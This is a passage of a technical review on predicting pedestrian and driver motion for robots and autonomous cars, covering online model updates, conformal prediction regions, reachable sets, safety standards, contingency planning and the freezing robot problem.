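| What changes | Evidence needed | Earliest effect |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of predictor, by a router | None from the new place | Immediately |
| Last layer | The person's next position | 0.1 to 0.5 seconds |
| Whole network, as in T4P | A recorded past and the full forecast period | About 4 or 8 seconds |
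| Latent corridor | For example, two people for 30 seconds | Minutes, including training |

In the Tempe crash, Uber's software had from 5.6 seconds until about 2.1 seconds before impact to predict that the woman would cross. T4P's shorter setting uses 0.9 seconds of past movement and 3 seconds of future movement, so its first complete training example about her would have been ready 1.7 seconds before impact, which was too late. A last-layer update could have used her movements much sooner. T4P could also have learned from other pedestrians beforehand, but only if others had crossed there that evening.

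Late evidence also changes which step size works best. *Training on the Future* (2026) measured this on traffic data, a series of numbers instead of individual paths. When the correct answers arrived after one step, a simple updating rule had a squared error of 6.57 with a large step size and 8.84 with a small one. When they arrived after 96 steps, the errors were 14.08 and 9.74, so the small step size was better. Recursive least squares did best, with its error rising only from 5.69 to 6.33. Without any updates the model was very poor, with an error of 86.10, so updating helped a great deal. But repeating the value from the previous cycle gave an error of 6.46, which even recursive least squares barely improved on when the answers were 96 steps late.

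### What an update can break

The software can treat one person's quirk as a general change. If it has adjusted its assumed walking speed to the slow man and the next pedestrian walks at 1.4 metres per second, its four-second forecast will be about 2.3 metres short. Keeping a separate estimate for each person avoids this, but T4P starts new road users from an average of the estimates in the previous scene. If that scene had only two pedestrians and one was running for a bus, the runner makes up half of the average. Similarly, a latent corridor learned while people were walking around a parked van is out of date once the van has gone.

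Networks can also get worse on old data as they fit new data, a problem that Wang and colleagues describe and that is usually called catastrophic forgetting. In *H2C* (2025), a trajectory predictor's miss rate on its first task rose by 28.76 percent after ordinary training on later tasks. A common remedy is replay, which mixes stored examples of old situations into the new training data.

Changing only a few parameters does not reliably prevent forgetting. In *ContinualDrive*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) trained two learned planners on seven groups of scenes in turn, updating them between drives. When they changed only 0.6 percent of one planner's parameters, its simulated driving score fell from 0.82 to 0.32. Most of the loss came from training on the last group, labelled "stationary", which harmed performance on the other groups about twice as much as when every parameter could change.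 When they replayed 512 stored examples from each earlier group, the score ended at 0.83.

None of the 24 updated planners in the main experiment drove measurably better than the version it would replace. For one of the two original planners, 6 of 12 updates reduced the error on recordings, but all 12 lowered the simulated driving score. A company that approved updates based on recordings would have released six planners that drove worse. The training procedure may partly explain the decline, because training on all the groups at once recovered much of the loss. Even then, the updates did not improve on the original.

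An average score can also hide new failures. In the same experiment, a typical update changed the result from pass to fail, or the reverse, in more than a quarter of the scenes it wasn't meant to improve. Yet the overall pass rate never fell by more than 6 percentage points. Li, Mao and colleagues therefore recommend counting the scenes that pass with the version in use but fail with each update.

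A car that updates its model ten times a second can't repeat such a test after every change. Engineers can test in advance if they limit what may change, for instance by keeping the assumed walking speed within a fixed range or adjusting only the weights on a few finished predictors. Testing every state that a whole network could reach by training on the road is much harder. Cars that learn separately would also stop being identical. Two of them might then be less likely to hit the same towed pickup, as two Waymo cars did in Phoenix, but a successful test of one car would be weaker evidence about the others.

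## Can prediction errors be bounded without assuming the model is right?

A model that keeps learning still makes mistakes, and nobody can test every version of it in advance. Conformal prediction, a family of statistical methods, bounds these errors without assuming the model is right. It measures how far the model's earlier forecasts missed, then draws a region around each new forecast, large enough to contain the person's actual position in a chosen share of cases, called the coverage. If a robot's planner keeps it out of a region with 90 percent coverage, the robot can hit the person in at most 10 percent of cases, whatever is wrong with the model. This guarantee requires new cases to resemble the ones already measured, so it can fail under distribution shift.

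### A region built from past errors

In split conformal prediction, engineers divide their recordings into two parts. They train the predictor on one part and use the other, the calibration set, only to measure its errors. Suppose the calibration set contains 99 people and the designer wants 90 percent coverage for forecasts one second ahead. The procedure is short:

1. Run the predictor on each of the 99 people and measure the distance between the forecast and the actual position.
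2. Sort the 99 errors from smallest to largest.
3. Take the 90th smallest, which might be 0.4 metres.
4. Draw a circle with that radius round every new forecast.

To see why this works, add the next person's error to the other 99. If that person comes from the same population as the rest, the new error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. It falls inside the circle if it takes one of the first 90, so the chance is 90 in 100. With n calibration errors and a permitted miss rate α, the radius is the p-th smallest error, where

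p = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. With only eight errors and a 90 percent target, p is 9. There is no ninth error, so the region has to be infinite.

This argument does not depend on how the predictor works. A poor predictor makes larger errors and gets a larger circle, but the coverage stays at 90 percent. Even a predictor that always guessed the middle of the room would reach 90 percent, with a circle that covered most of the floor. Good coverage is therefore no evidence of a good model, and the size of the circle is more informative.

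The 90 percent is also an average over all the calibration sets the engineers might have collected. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Long, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this average with the coverage for the set they actually have. With 99 errors, about one set in six would give less than 87 percent coverage, and about one in sixteen less than 85 percent. A designer who wants to be 95 percent sure of at least 90 percent coverage should use the 95th smallest error instead of the 90th. With 9,999 errors, coverage would rarely be more than a percentage point away from 90 percent.

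### New cases must resemble the calibration cases

Statisticians call the necessary condition exchangeability. It means the calibration cases and the new case would be equally probable in any order, as they are when they are all independent draws from one population. The coffee spill violates this condition. In the earlier three-way example, a region containing only "straight" covers 90 percent of people on a clear floor but 30 percent of those near the spill.

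The training data don't have to match the new cases, because only the calibration errors set the radius. *Hybrid Probabilistic Zonotopes for Identifiable and Refinable Predictive Uncertainty* (2026) reports a test on five recorded pedestrian scenes. For each scene, the predictor was trained on the other four and calibrated on half of the recordings from that scene. Coverage on the other half averaged 90.9 percent against a target of 90. It held because the calibration data came from the same scene as the test data. The paper instead says that the guarantee needs exchangeability but not identical distributions, which is a mistake, since exchangeable cases always have the same distribution.

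The same paper also calibrated on vehicles moving slower than 5 metres per second and applied the regions to faster ones. Coverage was 99.8 percent, because the fast vehicles followed straighter paths and were easier to predict. This shift happened to be harmless, but calibrating on the fast vehicles would presumably have left many slow ones uncovered.

Engineers can repair some failures of this kind by giving more weight to calibration errors from situations that have become more common. Gibbs and Candès (2021) note in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* that this works only if the engineers know how much more common each situation has become and the link between situation and behaviour stays the same. Weighting can therefore handle covariate shift but not concept drift. It also can't help with slow vehicles if the calibration set contains none.

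### Several time steps at once

A planner needs the person to stay inside the predicted regions for the whole manoeuvre. If there are 20 regions, one for each time step, and each independently misses the person 10 percent of the time, at least one will miss in 88 percent of manoeuvres.

*Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2022) bounds the errors at all steps together by dividing the permitted miss rate among the steps. The paper's experiment allowed a 5 percent miss rate over 20 steps, so each step could miss 0.25 percent of the time. With 2,000 calibration runs, the radius of the region at each step is the fifth-largest error at that step. In a simulation with three pedestrians, 498 of 500 test runs (99.6 percent) stayed inside every region, while the method guarantees at least 95 percent. The regions were larger than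 necessary because the division allows for the worst case, in which misses never coincide, whereas misses at neighbouring steps tend to happen together.

In a driving simulator, the same team had a car cross an intersection with four pedestrians 100 times, and it came closer than the required safety distance once. This is a good result, but the guarantee doesn't strictly cover it. The team divided the permitted 5 percent of misses among 30 steps, but the runs lasted 60, so misses could occur in up to 10 percent of runs. They also let the planner relax the distance rule when there was otherwise no solution. The method further assumes that people don't react to the car. *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) drops this assumption by recalibrating for each planned movement.

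A less wasteful approach gives each calibration run a single score, its largest error at any step. Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, first divide each error by the typical error at its step, so that the larger errors at distant steps don't determine every score. With 99 calibration runs, the 90th smallest score then gives 90 percent coverage for all the steps together. Dividing the 10 percent miss rate equally among 20 steps would instead require the 100th smallest of 99 errors at each step, which doesn't exist, so every region would be infinite.

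### Letting the region follow the errors

Split conformal prediction fixes the radius before the robot starts work. Gibbs and Candès instead let the robot adjust it after each forecast, in a method called adaptive conformal inference:

α(t+1) = α(t) + γ·(α − err(t))

Here α is the target miss rate, and err(t) is 1 if the person was outside the region at time t and 0 otherwise. The step size γ controls how fast the method reacts. The working miss rate α(t) replaces α in the formula for the radius, so a lower α(t) gives a larger region.

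With a target of 0.10 and a γ of 0.05, a miss lowers α(t) by 0.05 × (1 − 0.10) = 0.045. A hit raises it by 0.005, so nine hits offset one miss. The table uses the same 99 calibration errors as before.

| Misses in a row | α(t) | Radius of the next region |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.100 | 90th smallest error |
| One | 0.055 | 95th smallest |
| Two | 0.010 | 99th smallest, the largest on record |
| Three | −0.035 | Infinite |

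After the third miss, the region stays infinite for nine forecasts, until enough automatic hits have brought α(t) back to 0.010.

The infinite regions are also what makes the long-run guarantee possible. When α(t) is below zero, the person can't be outside the region, so α(t) has to rise. When it is above one, the region is empty, every forecast counts as a miss and α(t) has to fall. A number that stays within fixed limits while each miss takes away 0.045 and each hit adds 0.005 must, over a long time, see nine hits for every miss. Gibbs and Candès prove that after T forecasts the observed miss rate differs from the target by at most

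(max(α(1), 1 − α(1)) + γ) / (γ·T)

which is 19/T in this example. The proof makes no assumption about people, the predictor or exchangeability. People could change their behaviour at every step.

Most of that allowance is for too few misses, which happen when the regions are wider than necessary. Because α(t) starts at 0.10 and never falls below −0.05, the miss rate can exceed the target by at most 3/T, which is three percentage points after 100 forecasts. The guarantee doesn't limit when the misses occur. The first three forecasts could all be misses, as in the table, and a robot that updates ten times a second makes three forecasts in less than a third of a second. A method that repeatedly drew nine infinite regions and then an empty one would satisfy the guarantee without using any data about the person. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes the guarantee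 as weaker than the usual one because it holds only on average over the stream of data.

An average over many people can also hide a group for whom the regions have low coverage. If nine people in ten have 97 percent coverage and the tenth has 27 percent, the average is 90 percent. The tenth person might be a child or someone in a wheelchair, whose movements were rare in the training data. Split conformal prediction has the same weakness. A designer can calibrate separately for each group, but only if the sensors can tell the groups apart and there are enough recordings of each.

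A smaller γ keeps the regions steadier but weakens the guarantee. Gibbs and Candès used 0.005 in their experiments, which predicted how much share prices would fluctuate. At that value, the limit on excess misses rises from 3/T to 21/T, so after 100 forecasts the guarantee still allows a miss rate of up to 31 percent. A later version runs several step sizes side by side and gives more weight to those that have worked best.

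For forecasts several steps ahead, Dixit, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents*, update each prediction region using the error of an older forecast whose outcome has just been observed. Their guarantee covers only forecasts one step ahead. The regions for longer forecasts, which a planner needs except in an emergency, are reasonable estimates but have no proven guarantee.

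### Tests in simulated crowds

Most of the recent experiments put a simulated robot in a crowd and count collisions. In *Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling*, Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a robot by reinforcement learning, in which software learns from rewards and penalties. They used a variant of the adaptive method that directly increases the radius after a miss and shrinks it a little after a hit.

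Without the regions, the robot collided in 7.3 percent of trips and took 12.9 seconds on average. When the software also received the radii as inputs, collisions fell to 5.9 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. When training also limited how far the robot could intrude into the regions, collisions fell to 2.9 percent, but trips took 17.5 seconds. With the constant-velocity rule in place of the neural predictor, the collision rate was 3.7 percent, so the regions made up for much of the weakness of the simpler forecasts.

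These results come from crowds like those in training. *Risk-Sensitive Crowd Navigation with Adaptive Ellipsoidal Conformal Prediction* (Li, Guo and Li, 2026) tests the same approach in changed conditions, with 20 simulated people in a 12-metre square. It also replaces the circles with ellipses, which stretch in the direction where the forecasts for a person have been wrong. If people keep walking faster than predicted, the errors lie mostly along their path, and a circle large enough to cover those errors wastes space on both sides. The table gives the collision rate and the average travel time. CrowdNav++, an earlier system, uses forecasts without regions.

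| Crowd | CrowdNav++ | Circles (Yao and colleagues) | Ellipses (Li and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 12.4%, 14.0 s | 2.7%, 17.5 s | 2.2%, 17.0 s |
| Fast stream crossing the robot's path | 39.4%, 13.0 s | 26.8%, 18.8 s | 21.4%, 17.4 s |
| Two streams merging | 35.1%, 29.3 s | 19.9%, 31.7 s | 13.3%, 27.2 s |
| Most people speeding up mid-trip | 45.8%, 13.1 s | 30.1%, 17.8 s | 24.3%, 17.0 s |

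The regions reduced collisions in every row, and the ellipses allowed shorter trips than the circles. But even the best system collided six to eleven times as often in the changed crowds as in the familiar one, so adaptive regions reduce the harm from a distribution shift but leave much of it.

The coverage figures help explain why. In the crossing stream, the target was 90 percent for forecasts a quarter of a second ahead. The circles covered 88 percent of positions at the 10th time step, 52 percent at the 40th and 91 percent at the 80th, while the ellipses covered 88, 74 and 90 percent. Coverage was worst in the middle of the trip, and higher coverage later could not make up for the safety the robot had lost there. Averaged over the whole trip, the circles covered 77 percent and the ellipses 81 percent, although the ellipses took up 60 percent less area in the crossing and merging streams.

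The recovery at the end is weaker evidence than it looks, because many of the trips had already finished by the 80th step, which comes after 20 seconds. In the crossing stream, all the coverage figures for that step are multiples of 1/58, so they may rest on as few as 58 forecasts.

Li and colleagues also capped the size of the regions to leave the robot room to move, and they acknowledge that this voids the coverage guarantee. Even without the cap, a guarantee about averages would allow most misses to come in the middle of the trip.

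### When the regions are too wide to use

A region can be correct and still be useless to a planner, since an infinite region is certain to contain the person but leaves no path around it. Dixit and colleagues had this problem when they simulated a drone dodging a flying frisbee. With adaptive regions and a permitted failure rate of 5 percent, the drone avoided the frisbee every time the planner found a path, but the planner found one in only 80.9 percent of 1,000 simulations, compared with 97.6 percent using a standard filter that assumes bell-shaped errors. The adaptive regions let the drone pass closer to the frisbee on average, so the planner's failures came from sudden growth in the regions, which Dixit and colleagues attribute to step sizes that were too large. They did, though, limit the radius to the furthest the object could physically move in one time step.

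People make the problem worse because there are more of them to avoid. In *CoCoNav*, Guo, Ni and colleagues (2026) adapted this planner to a simulated robot crossing a 10-metre square. With eight people walking towards it, the robot took 102 seconds on average and never reached its goal within the time limit in ten trials. The new system from Guo and colleagues took 39 seconds and succeeded nine times, with no collisions. (What a robot should do when every path looks blocked is a problem in its own right.)

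Their system differs in how it sets the radius and how it plans around the regions. It adjusts the radius gradually after each hit or miss and adds a correction for any accumulated excess of misses. When searching for a path, the planner penalizes coming near a region instead of ruling out entry. A separate check then tests whether the path stays clear of every region. If the path fails, the software tests a short list of slower, turning and braking movements, and if none passes, the robot brakes.

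The new radius rule accounted for most of the improvement in the robot's progress. In another set of trials, with eight people walking in all directions, the robot reached its goal in two of ten trials with the older adaptive rule and in all ten with the new one. But it had two collisions with the new rule and one with the old. Ten trials are far too few to show which rule is safer, and a robot that is stuck most of the time has fewer chances to hit anyone while moving towards its goal.

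Guo and colleagues prove a long-run limit on how often the robot comes too close to someone, but they have to add the share of time steps in which it lost track of a person or no movement passed the check. If there are many such steps, the limit is too loose to guarantee much. The robot does record these steps, so an operator can find out how much they weaken the guarantee.

### Allowing for a change in advance

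Adaptive methods adjust to a change after their predictions miss. Robust conformal prediction enlarges the prediction regions beforehand, so that their coverage holds under any change up to a stated size. There are two simple ways to do this, and Long and colleagues compare more general forms of both.

A designer can allow for such a change by aiming for higher coverage or by adding a distance to the radius. If the change can turn at most 5 percent of all cases into misses, a designer who wants 90 percent coverage should aim for 95 percent, which means using the 95th smallest of the 99 errors as the radius. If the change can make any error at most 0.2 metres larger, a radius of 0.4 metres becomes 0.6 metres.

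Using a higher-ranked calibration error to set the region's size works well when there are many errors near the top of the ranking. When there are few, the next error up may be a metre larger, and the region grows far more than it needs to. Adding a distance to the region instead can avoid this jump, but someone has to know how much to add.

Rahaman and colleagues try to keep the added distance small by calibrating on data that resemble the new environment. Their robot first watches road users briefly and measures how fast they move sideways. A generative model, trained on several environments, then produces artificial forecast errors for that sideways speed. The software takes the radius from these errors and adds a margin for the generative model's mistakes.

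They tested this in a simulated two-lane corridor with two other road users, using ten environments increasingly different from the original, five of which were not used in training. When the robot planned its whole path at the start, calibrating on old data led to frequent safety violations, and calibrating on artificial data without the margin led to some. With the margin, the regions kept their 90 percent coverage in all ten environments and the robot was almost always safe. Replanning at every step also prevented many of the collisions, even where coverage was poor, because the robot could observe the road users again and correct for a failed forecast.

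The simulated changes were mild. For instance, the others' range of speeds rose from 0.5–1.0 to 0.55–1.05 metres per second. Planning could also be too slow. It reportedly took less than half a second with enough artificial data, but the simulated world updated every eighth of a second.

A more basic difficulty is knowing how large the change is. The method needs some data from the new environment or similar ones to estimate the margin, and Rahaman and colleagues say that nobody can know the size of a shift without prior knowledge. Robust conformal prediction therefore assumes that the change is no larger than the designer thinks, rather than that nothing has changed. This is a better assumption, and engineers can set the assumed limit cautiously, but the change can still exceed it if a robot meets a kind of behaviour nobody anticipated.

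### Rare but severe misses

Coverage counts a miss of five centimetres the same as a miss of five metres, even though the larger miss could mean that someone ran out in front of a robot. The 90th smallest of 99 errors doesn't change if the largest grows from 1 metre to 10.

Li and colleagues deal with this during training, using conditional value at risk, a measure from finance that averages the worst cases. Their software scores each simulated trip by how close the robot came to people and to their regions, then averages the worst 5 percent of recent trips. If this average is above 8, the software puts more weight on safety. Suppose that 95 trips score 1 each and five score 20 each. The average of all 100 trips is only 1.95, but the worst five average 20, so the software puts more weight on safety.

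The benefits of the new training and the ellipses depended on what had changed in the crowd. When people sped up mid-trip, the new training lowered collisions from 30.1 to 25.1 percent with the same circular regions, and the ellipses lowered them by only another 0.8 points. In the crossing stream, the training lowered collisions from 26.8 to 25.5 percent, and the ellipses lowered them further to 21.4 percent. The worst cases are the worst in the training simulation, so if nobody in the simulation runs, the average doesn't include runners.

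Another option is to bound the size of the errors instead of their frequency. *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control* (Gonzales, Mizuta and colleagues, 2026) does this for errors in the number a planner uses to judge its safety, rather than errors in the person's predicted position. Forecast errors that don't affect safety then need no extra margin. The method also adjusts the margin as the interaction unfolds, and the paper reports far fewer collisions than with earlier methods. But conformal risk control bounds an average, so one very large error can still occur if the others are small enough.

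## How should a machine move when it cannot rely on its prediction?

The most cautious planner ignores the forecast and avoids the reachable set, which is every place the person could physically reach in time. If someone can walk at up to 1.4 metres per second in any direction, the reachable set after two seconds is a circle with a radius of 2.8 metres and an area of 24.6 square metres.

A human model can make this area much smaller. If it rules out every heading outside a 90-degree range, a quarter of the circle remains (6.2 square metres), and the robot can use the other 18.5. But if the person then turns 60 degrees away from the middle of that range, they walk into space the planner treated as free.

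The full circle also depends on an assumption about how fast people can move. Someone jogging at 2.8 metres per second could be anywhere in 98.5 square metres after two seconds. An assumed top speed is at least easier to check than a forecast of where someone wants to go. The area also depends on how far ahead the machine plans, because it grows with the square of the time. At 1.4 metres per second, it is only 1.5 square metres after half a second.

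### Fixed speeds in safety standards

Factories have long used worst-case rules of this kind. ISO 13855, the international standard for how far safety equipment such as a light curtain must stand from a machine, assumes that people walk at 1.6 metres per second and that a hand reaches out at 2.0 metres per second at close range. In its 2010 edition, the basic formula for the minimum distance is

S = K·T + C

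where K is the approach speed, T is the time the machine takes to detect someone and stop, and C allows for how far a person can reach past the sensor before it reacts. For a machine that stops in half a second, S is 0.8 metres plus C. ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for robots that share a workspace with people, also uses 1.6 metres per second when the robot doesn't measure the person's speed, and adds the distance the robot itself covers before it stops. ISO took much of that document into the 2025 edition of ISO 10218, its main standard for industrial robots.

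The rule needs no forecast because it considers only the time the machine takes to stop. It therefore suits a robot arm much better than a car. A car braking at 7 metres per second squared from 45 mph takes 2.9 seconds to stop, and in that time a person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 4.6 metres. Under the rule, a car at that speed could never pass within 4.6 metres of a pedestrian. Drivers constantly pass closer than that because they predict that people on the pavement will stay there.

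People can also move faster than 1.6 metres per second. Someone running at 3 metres per second covers 1.5 metres in half a second, nearly twice the distance the formula allows for. The 1.6 figure is reasonable in a factory where few people run, but less so beside a school.

### Dropping only the unlikely actions

A machine can use its forecast without fully trusting it. Bansal, Bajcsy and colleagues (2019), in *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Framework for Predicting and Analyzing Human Motion*, use the human model only to rule out very unlikely actions. At each future step, their software drops every action whose probability is below a threshold δ, treats the rest as equally possible, and computes every position the person could reach with them.

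The difference appears over several steps. In the earlier three-way example, the clear-floor model gives each step to the left a probability of 0.05. A planner that multiplies probabilities gives two left steps in a row a probability of 0.0025, well below a 1 percent risk limit, so it may ignore the place they lead to. With δ at 0.02, each left step passes the test separately, so the place stays in the set. With δ at 0.10, the software would drop left steps, although 60 percent of people near the spill go left.

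The software also has to track how each possible step would change the probability it assigns to each goal. Someone who has just stepped towards the door is probably going to the door, so their next step is likely to go the same way. If the software used its initial probabilities at every step, it would be modelling a person who picks a new destination each time. Tracking the changes makes the computation grow exponentially with the number of possible goals but only linearly with the length of the forecast, so the method suits a short list of goals.

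Bajcsy tested the method on a person who walked to an unlisted goal midway between two listed ones. In the model, headings scatter around the direction of one listed goal or the other, with a standard deviation of 45 degrees. If the listed goals lie 45 degrees to the left and right, one step straight ahead is quite likely, but a long straight walk isn't. Over ten steps the scatter mostly averages out, so the person's overall direction would typically be within about 14 degrees of one of the listed goals. The ordinary forecast therefore gave too little probability to the path the person took, and a real wheeled robot using it collided with the person. When the robot avoided the full reachable set, its detour took it out of the test area. With the restricted set, it corrected its course early and reached its goal without a collision.

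In simulations of people whose paths ranged from direct to random, the restricted set took up about 45 percent of the full reachable set. It was about twice the size of the ordinary forecast, but it contained the person's path more reliably when the model was wrong.

Bansal and colleagues also state that the set is certain to contain the person if two conditions hold. The person takes only actions that a correct model would give a probability of at least δ, and the software's current belief also gives all of those actions a probability of at least δ. The belief's exact probabilities can therefore be wrong as long as it separates likely actions from unlikely ones correctly. Nobody can confirm in advance that it does so for a person whose goals are unknown. With δ at 0.02, a model that gave the sidestep a probability of 0.01 would fail the test.

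### Widening the set as confidence falls

The threshold in that method stays the same however badly the model predicts. Nakamura and Bansal (2022), in *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions*, instead let the range of possible actions grow as model confidence falls. They use Trajectron++, a neural network that forecasts another driver's steering and acceleration as bell curves. The software divides the variance of each curve by β, which it estimates much as in the coffee-spill test. β is 1 at full confidence and can fall to 0.03, which makes the curves about 5.8 times as wide. The software then uses the middle part of each curve as the limits on steering and acceleration, and finds every position the other car could reach within three seconds under those limits.

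Recomputing such a set from scratch takes too long in traffic. Nakamura and Bansal therefore trained a second neural network in advance to give the set for any starting speed and any limits on steering and acceleration, so the software only has to query the network on the road. The problem has 14 variables, while conventional methods can usually handle no more than about six.

This approach was tested on two recorded scenes in which a self-driving car approached an intersection at 21 metres per second. In one, another driver made a U-turn from the rightmost lane when Trajectron++ had predicted that the driver would stay put or creep forward. In the other, a driver ran a stop sign when the predictor had wrongly predicted that the driver would wait, because other cars nearby were waiting.

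| Scene | Conflict detected with β | Conflict detected without β |
|---|---|---|
| U-turn | 47 m before the stop line | 5.3 m before |
| Stop sign | 37.3 m before | 5.8 m before |

The simulated car needs 22 metres to stop from that speed, even at its maximum braking of 10 metres per second squared. Without the confidence estimate, the car ended up in the intersection and collided both times, but it stopped before the line when it used the estimate.

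These sets guarantee less than the term "reachable" suggests. Nakamura and Bansal kept only the middle 7 percent of each bell curve, which they chose to make the sets resemble those from random sampling. The range is less narrow than it sounds, because the calculation lets the driver hold the most extreme permitted steering for the full three seconds. But even at the lowest confidence, it covers only about 39 percent of the probability in the original curve, and a real driver can easily go outside it. Two scenes are also too few to show how often the wider sets would make a car brake unnecessarily.

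### Where the robot itself will be

A planner can leave enough room for the person and still cause a collision if the robot strays from its path. Fisac and colleagues' planner models their drone as a point that can change velocity instantly, which keeps planning fast. A real quadcopter has to tilt before it can speed up or turn, and wind can push it off course.

Before the flight, an existing method called FaSTrack calculates how far the drone could stray from its planned path in the worst case. In that case, the planner sets the path that is hardest to follow and the wind, up to a stated strength, always blows in the most harmful direction. The method produces a box around the planned position and control commands that keep the drone inside it. During the flight, the software adds the size of the box to a 0.3-metre safety square around the person. It then adds up the forecast probability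 that the person will be in the combined rectangle and rejects the planned point if the total exceeds 1 percent.

The 1 percent limit is meant to cover the whole flight, so the software should calculate the chance of a collision at any moment along the path. This would mean considering every path the person might take, which is too slow. Fisac and colleagues use the riskiest single moment instead:

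P(collision during the flight) ≈ max over t of P(collision at time t)

Suppose the risk of collision is 0.9 percent at each of ten moments. The planner accepts the path, although the total risk could be anywhere from 0.9 percent (if the same few walks would cause a collision at every moment) to 9 percent (if different walks would cause one at each moment). Assuming the moments are independent would give 8.6 percent, but Fisac and colleagues consider that assumption unrealistic and too cautious, because people move continuously.

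The shortcut can therefore only understate the risk. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge this and again count on replanning to make up for it. Bajcsy extends the planner to several people and does combine the risks they pose at the same moment. Five people who each pose a 0.9 percent risk together pose a risk of about 4.4 percent, so the planner rejects the path.

Replanning helps only if a safe path still exists when the forecast changes. The box doesn't ensure this, because it covers errors in the drone's flight, not errors in the forecast of the person.

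### Keeping a safe option open

Contingency planning tries to make sure of it in advance. The car prepares a separate continuation for each thing another driver might do, and all of them begin with the same stretch of driving. It follows this shared stretch until the branching time, when it should know enough to choose. *RACP* (2024) writes the cost that the planner minimises as

J_shared + Σ p(λ)·J(λ)

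where λ is one of the other driver's possible intentions, p(λ) is its forecast probability and J(λ) is the cost of the continuation for it. The shared part has to take every intention into account.

If a car is creeping out of a driveway 60 metres ahead, like the ones that Zoox's software misjudged, a robotaxi going 45 mph can carry on for about 1.5 seconds before it has to brake, because it needs 29 metres to stop. At 25 mph it needs 9 metres, so it has about 4.6 seconds to see what the other driver does before braking.

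Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) review such methods in *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* and contrast them with reactive methods, which switch to a fallback once the software has detected a problem. They argue that a planner should keep both options open until the other driver has clearly committed, whether the forecast rates a cut-in as likely or unlikely. As an example, they suggest treating the driver as committed when the probability of one outcome passes 95 percent. This advice is somewhat at odds with the cost formula, which gives very little weight to an intention with a forecast probability of 2 percent. A planner can resolve this by requiring every continuation to be free of collisions, instead of adding the danger to the cost.

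A contingency plan also covers only the possibilities that someone has listed. Zheng and colleagues call these "known unknowns", events whose form the designers know but not when they will happen. Uber's software assigned no goal to a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk, so a contingency planner using its forecasts would have had no plan for that crossing.

Choosing the branching time is the hardest part. *Analyzing Human Models that Adapt Online* (2021) points out that the plan is safe only if the software has correctly identified the other driver's intention by then. Bajcsy simulated a self-driving car turning left while an oncoming driver either went straight or turned. One planner guarded against both possibilities throughout, one branched after 0.33 seconds, and one branched after the longest time the software might need to reach 90 percent confidence. The table gives averages,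 and a negative gap means the cars overlapped.

| Planner | Initial belief about the driver | Distance left to the goal | Smallest gap between the cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guards against both | Not used | 6.88 m | 0.73 m |
| Branches after 0.33 s | Correct | 5.13 m | 0.19 m |
| Branches after 0.33 s | Even | 6.10 m | −0.76 m |
| Branches after 0.33 s | Wrong | 5.13 m | −1.55 m |
| Branches at the longest learning time | Correct | 2.33 m | 0.58 m |
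| Branches at the longest learning time | Even | 3.42 m | 0.55 m |
| Branches at the longest learning time | Wrong | 5.25 m | 0.54 m |

With the later branching time, the car kept nearly as large an average gap as when it guarded against both, and it got further. The gaps varied a lot, with standard deviations of 0.77 to 0.95 metres between runs, so the averages don't rule out collisions in some runs.

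The longest learning time also comes from a model of the driver. It assumes that the driver behaves as ambiguously as possible but chooses only actions that the model gives a probability of at least 0.27. A driver who does something less likely could make learning take longer than this.

Software can be slow to learn what people are doing even when they behave as expected. In an example from Bansal and colleagues, a pedestrian either walks straight or wanders at random, and the software starts out 90 percent sure that they are wandering. If the person walks straight, the software takes between 3.2 and 11.2 seconds to become 90 percent sure of that. A car that must guard against both possibilities for 11 seconds gains little from a contingency plan. Sometimes a car learns nothing by waiting. In a left-turn scene from *Contingencies from Observations* (2021), the car has to enter the intersection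 to find out whether the other driver will yield.

### When every path looks blocked

Any kind of caution can leave a robot without a path it can take. Trautman and Krause (2010) call this the freezing robot problem in *Unfreezing the robot*. Once a crowd is complex enough, the planner rates every path forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless detours, even though people walk through the same crowd without trouble.

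The reachable sets from the start of the section can cover most of a floor within two seconds. If people are scattered at random, one for every ten square metres, the full circles for two seconds ahead leave only about 9 percent of the floor free, while the quarter-circles leave 54 percent. With 0.55 people per square metre, the quarter-circles leave 3 percent and the full circles practically nothing.

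Trautman (2013) argues in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* that sharper forecasts are not enough, because a robot can freeze even if it knows exactly where everyone will walk. If a group walks towards it shoulder to shoulder, their predicted paths leave no gap, and the robot has to go all the way round them. In one cafeteria run, a robot hit a wall while trying to get out of people's way. Many researchers had concluded that robots needed sharper forecasts. Some built more detailed models of individual walkers, and others stopped the forecast's uncertainty from growing with time, on the grounds that the robot would soon replan anyway.

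People get through because they make room for each other. Trautman's remedy is to predict the robot's path and everyone else's together:

P(all paths) ∝ P(robot's path) × Π P(person i's path)·ψ(robot, person i)

The factor ψ is near zero when the robot and person i would come too close to each other, and near one otherwise. The most probable combination of paths is therefore usually one in which everybody bends their path a little. The robot follows its own path from that combination and recalculates as people move.

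Trautman tested this in 488 runs in a busy dining hall at the California Institute of Technology. In crowds of nearly one person per square metre, the best version did about as well as a human steering the robot by remote control. A planner that expected no cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often. A third planner, which used a common method to react to nearby obstacles, could not cope with crowds denser than 0.55 people per square metre. This is good evidence that expecting cooperation helps, at least among students and staff who are willing to step aside for a robot.

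*Frozone* (2020) instead describes software meant to keep a robot from getting stuck. The software works out which pedestrians are likely to block the robot, marks the area where that would happen and steers the robot away from it. This should help when there is open space to steer into, but in a packed dining hall there may be none.

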